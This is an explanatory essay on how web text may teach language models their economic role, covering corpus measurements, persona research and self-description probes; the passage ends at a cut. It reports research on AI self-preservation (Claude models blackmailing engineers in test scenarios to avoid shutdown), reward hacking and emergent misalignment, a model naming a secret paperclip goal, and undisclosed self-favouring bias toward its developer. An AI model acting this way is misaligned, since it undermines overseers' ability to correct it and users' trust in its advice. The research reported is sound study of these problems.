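# What web-scale text teaches language models about their own economic role

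## How a language model could learn its economic role from text

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting text, most of it from the web. That text includes a great deal of business and marketing writing, some of it about AI, such as product pages for automation software, consultants' reports on productivity and articles about which jobs will disappear. So a model is trained on many accounts of AI's economic role before anyone asks it a question, and those accounts may shape what it later writes about itself, workers and careers. No known experiment has tested this directly by varying the amount of business or marketing text about AI in a model's training and measuring the result, but there is a plausible mechanism and a fair amount of evidence from related cases.

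### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a language model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the one that did come next. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has not been trained as an assistant.

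Suppose someone types "AI will replace" into a base model. The model continues the text as a document, and those three words could appear in many kinds of document. One continuation might be "repetitive back-office work, freeing your team to focus on growth", as on a software vendor's website. Another might be "all of us, and the people in charge don't care", as on a forum. Over many runs, each kind appears roughly as often as one would expect from the training text. If a company slogan and a "Book a demo" button come before the phrase, most continuations will resemble the vendor's.

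Post-training covers the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations. They also use preference optimisation, which compares pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form. A third method, reinforcement learning, rewards answers that score well. The model now writes the assistant's turn in a dialogue. If the user asks whether AI will replace bookkeepers, the slogan has become unlikely, and the model will probably write a careful paragraph distinguishing tasks from whole jobs. That paragraph could have come from the example conversations, the people who judged the answers, or newspaper columns in the pretraining text, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

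The two stages differ less than the change in output suggests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a base model works as a rough assistant if its prompt opens with sample conversations; one early set-up used fourteen. A finished assistant can also still behave like a base model. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued the line as if it were part of the metadata in a programmer's notebook file, instead of writing a poem.

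Some developers add a stage called midtraining, in which the model keeps predicting ordinary documents, but ones selected or written for a purpose. Much of the experimental evidence comes from this stage because researchers can apply it to an existing base model instead of pretraining a new one.

### Three outcomes to measure

"Economic role" is a loose phrase, so testing it requires measurable outcomes. One is whether a model describes itself as a tool, a colleague or a substitute for staff when asked what it is and what its work is for. Another is its attitude to replacing people, which can be seen when it has to choose whether a task or a budget goes to an AI system or a person. The last is the career advice it gives someone who is choosing a degree or thinking of leaving a job.

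A model's description of its own role, its choices between human and machine workers, and its career advice can be inconsistent with one another. A model might call itself a mere helper and still choose software over a clerk in a budgeting exercise. Another might show no preference between human and machine workers, yet advise every school-leaver to go into machine learning.

### Out-of-context learning

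Web text matters only if a model uses statements from its training in conversations where nobody repeats them, which is called out-of-context learning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates a demanding form of it by asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", without writing out any steps, has presumably combined two facts that appear nowhere in the conversation (Swift was born in 1989, and Cela won in 1989).

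*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can act on a description it read in training, which is harder than answering questions about it. The researchers gave GPT-3 further training on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. They then asked the model to respond as Pangolin to ordinary questions. Accuracy was about zero when the training set repeated each description in the same words, but the model began to act on the descriptions when each was reworded in 300 ways, and larger models did better. The model had some success even when the prompt named only the invented company behind Pangolin, which meant it had to combine information from two documents to know to answer in German.

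The need for rewording suggests that marketing copy could teach a model about its economic role, because such copy repeats a few claims about AI (it saves time, it cuts costs, it never sleeps) in many different wordings. Still, GPT-3 is an old model, and its extra training was concentrated, whereas a base model's training data mixes vendors' claims with everything else on the web. Berglund and colleagues also found that when two sources supplied facts about a chatbot, models learned to favour the more reliable one, at least when recalling the descriptions. A model could similarly learn to give sales copy less weight than more reliable sources.

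For a statement about chatbots in general to affect a chatbot's behaviour, the model must also apply it to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare a model that fails to do this to Brad Pitt waking with amnesia and reading in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He doesn't act on this because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt.

### The persona account

One theory of how models cross that gap starts from the observation that predicting text means predicting people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he wants it himself. The story ends with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model needs some representation of what David wants. On this view, pretraining gives the model a large cast of personas, which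 are characters it can adopt when it writes, each with traits, aims and a way of speaking. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which the model then adopts by default. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes the user as "talking not to the AI itself but to a character".

The account explains some otherwise bizarre results. For example, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the code mentions harming anyone. This pattern is known as emergent misalignment. A person who slips security holes into a customer's software is more likely than most to be malicious, and training on the code makes the Assistant more like such a person.

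Measurements inside models also lend support. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, recorded a model's average internal activity while it wrote as a character with a given trait, $\bar{h}^{+}$, and while it wrote as the opposite character, $\bar{h}^{-}$. The difference, $v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$, is a direction that researchers can add to the model's activity as it writes to strengthen the trait. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions taken from early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant. The study covered evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, none of which is an economic trait. Evil, which is common online and easy to imitate, formed quickly, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. It is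 unknown whether "cheap replacement for office staff" forms as a character at all.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The model might simulate the Assistant without any aims of its own, so that everything purposeful in its output belongs to the character. Or it might have its own aims behind the Assistant character. They also expect that far heavier post-training could teach behaviour from scratch, which would make the model depend less on characters from the web.

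If this account is even roughly right, text about AI is especially important. One of the first things post-training teaches a model is that the Assistant is an AI, so everything the model has absorbed about AIs becomes a possible guide to playing that part. In the clearest example, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. This is the stock goal of AIs in takeover stories, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training gave it to the model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that text about AI shifts the spread of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on when it acts as a given persona, which they call the "alignment prior".

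If a language model can pick up a goal from science fiction, it could also learn its economic role from brochures about tireless digital employees. This is an extrapolation, because the paperclip answer came from a prompt that all but demanded a secret, and Tice and colleagues varied text about AI safety, a very different subject from commerce.

The Assistant draws on human characters as well as on text about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Research on the "Assistant Axis" found that several models' internal representations of the Assistant are close to those of helpful human professionals. Decades of writing by and about consultants, clerks and careers advisers may therefore have shaped the Assistant's idea of work more than anything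 written about AI. This makes a businesslike manner weak evidence that a model learned its role from AI marketing.

### Five links between a web page and a user

The claim that web text teaches models their economic role consists of five linked claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

| Link | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|
| Text about AI's economic role is common in training data | Counts and classifications of documents in open training collections |
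| The model absorbs it | Probes of base models; training on added documents, followed by questions |
| The effect survives post-training | The same model compared before and after each later stage |
| It shows in answers | Questionnaires, audits of advice and choice experiments on finished assistants |
| It changes what users do | Trials that give people different answers and follow their decisions |

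Most studies test only one link in the chain from training text to a model's answers. An audit can show that an assistant keeps recommending AI careers, but not where that tendency came from. Only an experiment that changes the training text and tracks the effect through to the model's final answers can test several links at once.

The evidence conflicts most on whether what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* examines why earlier Claude models, in fictional test scenarios, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic concluded that this happened largely because post-training had failed to remove a tendency already present in the pretrained model, rather than because post-training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories of admirable AIs, cut the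 blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further test on smaller models, the versions that started out better behaved remained so through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a contrasting result. Its researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, then put both through post-training for reasoning. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. They showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations, and their average scores were indistinguishable on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The two companies used different documents and tests, and OpenAI left out safety training, so both results could be correct. OpenAI's result probably matters more for economic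 attitudes, since a question about someone's career seldom resembles the press releases a model might learn those attitudes from.

The opposite mistake is to attribute an effect of post-training to web text. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B a psychological questionnaire about the nature of the world. The base model's answers on whether the world is good, safe and alive fell within the human range. The post-trained version's answers were markedly bleaker on all three, which someone who had tested only that version might have attributed to web text.

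Testing only the base model may miss an economic lean that appears after post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose pretraining text carried a desired persona's values from the start. At the end of pretraining, they scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for ordinary models, a gap that chance could easily produce. Most of the difference emerged only after post-training.

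### Facts, stances and accurate reports

"Firms adopt AI to cut costs" is a factual claim, while "Firms should adopt AI to cut costs" is a stance. A model can learn the factual claim and use it correctly in an essay on corporate strategy without having any tendency to recommend layoffs. Marketing copy makes this distinction harder to see because its descriptions are also pitches, and so do tests that only ask a model what it thinks. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use a definition of belief that works for such cases, in which a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. By that definition, a model holds a stance only if the stance affects its choices.

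What a model says about its economic role can differ from how it acts. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models play dispatchers choosing crews for trading ships. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, that rate fell to 13%. Yet in conversation both models could recite the charter and said they preferred rules to profit at about the same rate, so a questionnaire would have missed the change.

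In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar split. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (passing a test without doing the task) as acceptable. Afterwards the model described the practice favourably, even under hostile questioning. But when it then learned to cheat on coding tests, it became broadly misaligned, more so than a model that had never seen the documents. A deeply held belief that reward hacking is acceptable should have prevented this. When the documents tied reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model did not already have, later training did bring those views out. It seems easier to teach a model new associations than to replace old ones. If so, a model's economic stance may depend a good deal on which associations it formed first.

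A model whose answers favour AI is not necessarily biased. If an assistant warns a student that demand for bookkeepers is falling, and demand is in fact falling, the warning is good advice even if the model learned it from a vendor's blog. AI prominence is how often AI appears in a model's recommendations and how highly it ranks, whether or not that is too much. Pro-AI bias means rating AI-related options more favourably than recorded outcomes or matched alternatives justify, so establishing it requires a benchmark.

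Records of wages and hiring can serve as a baseline for judging whether a model's career advice is biased. Where those records are missing, researchers can change a detail that should not affect the answer and see whether it does. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user mentioned a possible investment and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than when it was in OpenAI, while GPT models did not favour either company in this way. The pattern was similar when a user considering a move to a less interesting job asked for research on how much interesting work matters, and only the companies' names changed. Most models never mentioned a possible bias. Equal answers would not have proved neutrality in general, since a model may have no preference between the two names.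 A model's lean towards its own developer could also easily come from post-training rather than web text. The corresponding test for career advice would hold pay, entry requirements and prospects fixed, and change only whether the job involves AI.

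## What the training text contains: measurements of web corpora

If business writing teaches models their economic role, their training text should contain a good deal of it. Outsiders can't check this for the best-known models because the leading laboratories do not publish their mixtures, meaning the share of each kind of text in the training set. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a study from NVIDIA, notes that most developers of leading models also do not disclose how they turn raw text into a finished training set.

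Researchers instead study open collections, where most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly scans the public web and publishes each scan. The most widely used models are also trained on filtered versions of these scans, so measuring their contents provides indirect evidence about closed models.

### Sorting the web by topic and format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed count. Its tool, WebOrganizer, labels every page with one of 24 topics (what the page is about) and one of 24 formats (what kind of page it is). For example, an accountancy firm's page advertising its tax service would get the topic "Finance & Business" and the format "Product Page".

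The team defined each category and had Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, label sample pages, revising the definitions where the model's labels were uncertain. Labelling the whole web this way would have cost far too much, so they trained two classifiers, each nearly 3,000 times smaller than Llama, to reproduce its labels. They trained the classifiers first on a million labels from a cheaper model, then on 80,000 from Llama. The team ran them on the 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text left from 1.6 trillion after removing junk and duplicates.

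On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human readers, and they exclude the roughly one-fifth of pages whose format the large model was unsure about. The percentages below are good enough for comparing large categories, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

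| Category | Whole corpus (%) | After FineWeb-Edu filter (%) | After DCLM filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organisational news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organisational "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| *The four formats above, added up* | 18.8 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
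| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

Finance & Business is the third-largest topic in the corpus, behind entertainment and politics. Product pages are the second-largest format, after personal blogs. Together, product pages, organisational news, spam and ads, and organisational "about" pages make up 18.8% of the cleaned text. Organisations mostly use these formats to present themselves or what they offer.

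### What quality filters do to commercial text

After cleaning a corpus, developers usually apply a quality filter, a classifier that decides which pages to keep. Wettig and colleagues examined two filters common in open research. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how educational a large model would rate a page. The DCLM filter is cruder and scores a page by how closely its words and word pairs resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. For each filter, the team kept the highest-scoring pages, up to 30 billion tokens, or about 15% of the corpus.

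Neither filter targets advertising, but both remove most of it. The four formats' combined share of the text falls from 18.8% to 8.6% with FineWeb-Edu and to 5.1% with DCLM. The full corpus holds about 38 billion tokens in those formats, of which FineWeb-Edu keeps roughly 2.6 billion (about 7%) and DCLM 1.5 billion (about 4%). Each filter keeps 15% of all text.

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters keep different amounts of the text that a model might learn careers advice from. FineWeb-Edu halves the share of Finance & Business text and raises Education & Jobs from 5.5% to 8.7%, while DCLM cuts Education & Jobs to 3.5% and reduces business text only slightly. FineWeb-Edu also quadruples the share of knowledge articles, which are neutral explanations like those on Wikipedia, and DCLM raises the share of comment sections from 8.3% to 12.4%. Two developers who start from the same crawl could therefore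 train one model mainly on explanations of the job market and another on many arguments about it.

Developers can also set the mixture themselves, by raising the share of some kinds of document and cutting others. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and searched for the formats that would most improve scores on two standard tests, one of school and professional knowledge and one of common sense. Their best mixture gave the four commercial formats 6.8%, with spam at practically zero. They caution that these predictions are noisy and may not hold for larger models. Still, three different methods all cut commercial text by more than half, and a developer trying to raise benchmark scores would probably do the same without thinking about marketing.

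This weakens the case that models learn their role from marketing material, though perhaps by less than the percentages suggest. Filters remove individual pages, but the same claim can appear on many pages. If a vendor's announcement that its software does the work of ten clerks fails the filter, a magazine feature repeating the claim may pass. The DCLM filter, which favors text resembling GPT-4's answers, might well score a smooth explainer on "how automation is transforming accounting" above the advertisement it draws on. Nobody has traced claims through a filter to see how often this happens.

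Removing duplicates has a similar limit. Parmar and colleagues found that models did better after exact and near copies of documents were deleted, and best when the older copy was kept. This reduces a press release reprinted by fifty sites to one or a few copies, but most of fifty rewritten versions would survive. Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiment showed that reworded statements are the ones models learn to act on.

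### Why these formats are a rough proxy for marketing

The 18.8% figure includes a lot of non-commercial text. WebOrganizer's definitions of organisational "about" pages and organisational news cover universities, government agencies and charities as well as companies. WebOrganizer also counts a university course description as a product page. A health department's notice about flu vaccines would fall into the same category as a start-up's announcement of a digital sales agent.

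The figure also excludes a lot of promotional text. Product catalogues count as "content listings", which make up another 7.9% of the corpus. A consultant's post about how AI doubled a client's output counts as a personal blog, and "12 AI tools that will replace your marketing team" counts as a listicle. The DCLM filter does not reduce either format's share much. Listicles make up 3.1% of the filtered corpus, and the share of personal blogs rises to 26.0%. So most of the promotional text that reaches a model may read like advice.

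Parmar and colleagues used a different method and got compatible results. They trained their own classifiers and applied them to every Common Crawl snapshot available up to August 2023, more than 90 of them. News articles, blogs and websites (homepages for organisations, products and individuals) made up over 65% of the total. Conversation was rare. Finance, however, was among the least common subjects, along with law and science.

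Finance & Business came third in WebOrganizer's ranking, which is consistent with the shortage Parmar and colleagues report because the two categories overlap little. WebOrganizer's includes marketing, human resources, corporate communication, insurance and credit cards. Parmar and colleagues treat finance as a technical field, and recommend making up the shortage with company filings to the US securities regulator. They also count documents, whereas Wettig and colleagues measure the amount of text. The two results can both be true if companies write a lot about themselves on the web and few people write carefully about finance. If writing about labour markets follows the same pattern, the training text will contain many more firms' descriptions of what their software does for staffing than economists' checks of those claims.

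### What the text says about AI and jobs

No published study has measured what share of a training corpus concerns AI and employment. WebOrganizer has no category for AI, and a page about chatbots in call centres could fall under business, jobs, software, technology or politics. The nearest figure, 9.30% of one pretraining corpus, is much too broad because it counts everything flagged by a blocklist meant to catch text about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people write about AI is still fairly scarce.

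Content analyses of news are the best substitute. They more often examine coverage of AI as a whole than of jobs, and news articles made up only 9.0% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, but they show that tone depends heavily on who is talking. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three prominent US daily newspapers, found mostly cautious coverage that focused on everyday uses and present effects. The tone was more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, as is always the case on a company's website.

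*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared news coverage of AI across regions. It used 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024, plus 4,000 articles on other subjects. Two language models summarised the moral of each article in one sentence and rated its tone. North American stories focused more on scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and less on progress and prosperity. About 33% of them were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

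But North American articles on other subjects were more negative still, at about 41%, so much of the apparent worry about AI reflects the usual tone of North American news. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap between North America and the other regions in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. A model is trained on AI coverage alongside everything else, so predictions of its attitude from its training text should account for AI coverage being less negative than the rest. In the North American AI articles, the tone was worst for politics, law, media and entertainment, and better for health care, retail and finance. A model could therefore learn a bleaker account of AI in film than in banking, whatever the real prospects of people working in those industries.

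The study closest to business writing is *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026). Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, three journalists on a fellowship, hand-coded 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They rated the headline and subheading as positive in 47% of the articles, neutral in 32% and negative in 21%. A third of the articles were mainly about strategy and company positioning. Trade publications were the most positive, while national news media gave more space to working life and regulation. Coverage was more critical when it was about employees. Companies that don't use AI rarely appeared, and when they did, they were often framed negatively.

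Danish newspapers are a tiny part of any large model's training data, and a headline can be more positive than its article. But the difference between themes still applies more broadly. These articles associate AI with good news when the story is about the firm and with worse news when it is about the staff. A model trained on similar coverage could give upbeat answers to a manager asking about strategy and sombre ones to an employee asking about redundancy, so no single "attitude to AI" would describe it.

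Counting positive and negative articles may also miss a premise that newspapers share. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found less hype than critics had assumed. They also found a recurring idea that AI is coming, though nobody can say what it will bring, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability". This idea can underlie both worried and enthusiastic articles. If models absorb anything from the news about AI at work, they seem more likely to absorb this shared premise than either worry or enthusiasm.

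There is little evidence on corporate writing. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) offers a way to measure how job advertisements present AI. A small language model turns each advertisement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compare this list with the averages for two sets of terms, one about helping workers ("assist", "decision support") and one about replacing them ("autonomous", "replace"). A positive score on their framing index means that the advertisement presents AI as a collaborator, and a negative score means that it presents AI as a substitute. The method takes little enough computation to run on a training corpus. It would need care, because "automation" is among the replacement terms, so an advertisement for an automation engineer might get a negative score even though it offers a job.

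Tone can also be mistaken for evidence. Bouquet, Sheffi and Kaboli (2026) scored the automation risk of tasks, jobs and sectors, using sentiment in two million news articles as a proxy. This may be useful for following a fast-moving subject, but it makes an occupation's score depend partly on how journalists write about it. A language model trained on the same articles faces the same problem, without anyone labeling sentiment as a proxy.

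### An example of a disputed claim

The web also contains both sides of factual disputes about AI and jobs. TechEquity's *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026) reviewed 28 widely cited studies of AI and job losses, and found caveats about method and large gaps in the data behind the alarming headlines. Headlines spread more widely than caveats, so a model's training text probably repeats the alarming figures far more often than it includes their qualifications.

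In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) challenge AI developers' own claims about automation. They cite Anthropic research that, by their account, shows language models could theoretically replace up to 94% of computer and mathematical work. They also cite OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT 5.2 matched or beat professionals on 74.9% of the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of office work. The word "theoretically" matters because figures like the 94% describe exposure, the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks in a job, and do not forecast how many people will lose their jobs.

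To test the claim of expert-level work, Perrett and colleagues reused a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times. Three of its programs failed to run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the human field, and none matched the best entries. Two produced estimates that were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 is normally considered large. They object that an average score conceals such failures, which an employer deciding whether to replace a statistician would want to know about.

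The experiment tested one task on a model that OpenAI has since superseded, and the model couldn't run its program and fix it. The result can't establish how current systems perform, and the paper's broader claim that language models cannot reason goes well beyond what the test measured. The paper is still an example of the kind of argument that a training corpus contains. It also cites a survey of company pilot projects in which 95% brought no return. A model may therefore be trained on both the claim that AI can do 94% of a profession's work and the claim that 95% of attempts to use it fail. Which claim it repeats could depend on how often each appears, how each is worded and which sources it has learned to treat as reliable, but none of this is known for real corpora.

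### How much of the web machines now write

An increasing share of web text comes from language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of all pages in the latest snapshot, and 32.8% of English-only pages, contained text that AI had written or edited. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

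Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. Suppose a detector catches a fraction $s$ of AI text and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of human text. If the true share of AI pages is $\theta$, the share it flags will be

$$q = \theta s + (1-\theta) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Open Pangram, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used, caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English samples. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online came from a language model. If a detector with those rates flags 27% of pages, the true share of AI-written pages is about 33%. The team's full statistical model extends this correction by adding a second detector for English pages and letting the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. Its estimates are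 much less certain in other languages, where Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in tests.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) used the same detector but found a far lower share, with 10% of English-language pages showing significant signs of AI authorship in July 2026. Pew did not correct for errors, but this explains only part of the gap, because putting 10% into the formula with a false-alarm rate of 1% (the share of pages Pew's detector flagged in 2021) gives about 13%. The rest probably comes from the teams' different thresholds. Pew's low false-alarm rate suggests a strict threshold, which would miss pages that AI had only lightly edited.

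Old pages also lower the total. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Pew found signs of AI in over a third. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled new websites from the Internet Archive and found a similar share, roughly 35%, by mid-2025.

Machine-written pages are most common on commercial sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate their share at 29.5% on .com addresses, 14.6% on .org, and about 6% on .edu and .gov. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the least-connected sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. In the most-connected group, which includes Harvard and the *Financial Times*, the share was 11.6%. Nobody has sorted machine-written pages by format, but many may be product and "about" pages, since these make up most of a site like a roofing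 contractor's.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that AI had written or modified over 25% of the press release text on Newswire when the share peaked in late 2023, and around 15% on two other services. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found AI use in roughly 9% of articles published in the summer of 2025, much of it at small local papers. The dates and methods differ, but companies seem to have adopted language models for writing sooner than newspapers, which cover companies more sceptically.

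AI-generated text could change what the web says about AI and work even if nobody's opinion changes. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI text and found support for two: that it narrows the range of meaning on the web, and that it makes the tone more positive. A business owner who asks a chatbot for a page about the firm's new scheduling software may get a more cheerful account of automation than the owner would have written.

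Assistant-written text on the web also makes causes harder to trace. A phrase such as "AI handles the routine work so your people can focus on what matters" may have come from an earlier assistant, which may have learned it in post-training. If a newer base model then learned the phrase in pretraining, a researcher who found it in that model would reasonably but wrongly attribute it to human marketing. A base model trained only on pages from before 2022 would avoid this problem, but its training data would contain almost nothing about chatbots and jobs.

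## How models describe themselves and their work: probes and questionnaires

A training corpus shows what a model could have learned about AI's economic role. To find out what it did learn, researchers question the model, watch which tasks it picks, or measure its internal activity while it writes. The main difficulty is that post-training also teaches a model how to talk about itself.

### Asking a model who it is

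The simplest test is to ask a model "Who are you?" without a system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation and often include the model's name. A post on the forum LessWrong, *who do llms self identify as*, describes a survey that asked 190 models questions like this in eight languages. About 8% of the answers gave another model's name, usually ChatGPT or Claude. Most models rarely made this mistake, but some models' mistakes followed a pattern. When Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 got its own name wrong only in Chinese.

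No company would deliberately train its assistant to introduce itself as a competitor's product, so these answers suggest that a model can learn part of its self-description from text by or about other AIs. That text could be web pages, since ChatGPT was for a while the standard example of a chatbot. It could also be another assistant's answers, which some developers use as training data, a practice known as distillation. The OLMo models might help separate the two explanations, because their training data is public and their wrong answers nearly always name ChatGPT.

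No known study has counted how often models call themselves a tool, a colleague or a replacement for staff when nobody has told them what they are. Some of these labels do appear on the web. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) collects examples of companies and blogs presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, including an OpenAI post that says "These types of tools can enhance daily life". But research on self-description has tended to focus on more philosophical questions. In *models differ in identity propensities*, for example, 15 models rated different accounts of what their "I" refers to.

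Even a careful count of the labels models give themselves would reveal little about what they learned from web text, because developers write their own descriptions of the model's role and train on them. A finished model that calls itself "a helpful assistant" may be repeating its developer's words.

### Finding the Assistant in a model's activity

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to see which characters the default persona most resembles. Each model played 275 roles, ranging from consultant and tutor to ghost and leviathan. It played each role under five prompts and answered the same 240 questions every time, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model then judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not.

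As a model writes, its state at any one layer is a list of several thousand numbers. Lu and colleagues recorded these lists at a middle layer and averaged them over everything the model wrote in a given role to get a role vector. They also computed this kind of average for the model answering as itself. Roles that the model treats as similar have similar vectors.

Hundreds of such lists are too many to interpret by eye, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences. For example, people's height, arm length and shoe size tend to rise together, so a single "size" score can replace much of the detail. For the roles, between 4 and 19 scores accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model.

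The most important score ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with bards, ghosts and hermits at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was about 3% of the way in from the professional end, but nearer the middle on the other leading scores. These patterns explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects a reply's topic and sentence structure.

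Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\bar{h}_{r}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average for the default Assistant, $\bar{h}_{r}$ is the vector for role $r$, and $N$ is the number of roles that the model fully played. If the lists were only two numbers long, with an average of (5, 2) for the Assistant and (1, 2) for the roles, the axis would be (4, 0), so the Assistant would differ from the other characters only in the first number. Adding a multiple of $a$ to the model's activity, which is known as steering, pushes the model towards the Assistant, and subtracting one pushes it away.

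Steering changed how the finished models described themselves. When researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When steered away from the Assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often invented nonhuman identities. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama began writing mystical, theatrical prose.

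In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found independent support for a default Assistant in a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. They broke the model's activity into thousands of features and compared three situations: answering normally, playing a role such as an English teacher or a factory robot, and writing a story. The roles kept a core of features associated with the Assistant that the story characters lacked. Few of these features directly brought out Assistant-like behaviour, so the details are uncertain. But the result suggests that asking an assistant to "answer as an accountant" doesn't cleanly show what it learned about accountants in pretraining.

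### How a base model completes "My job is to"

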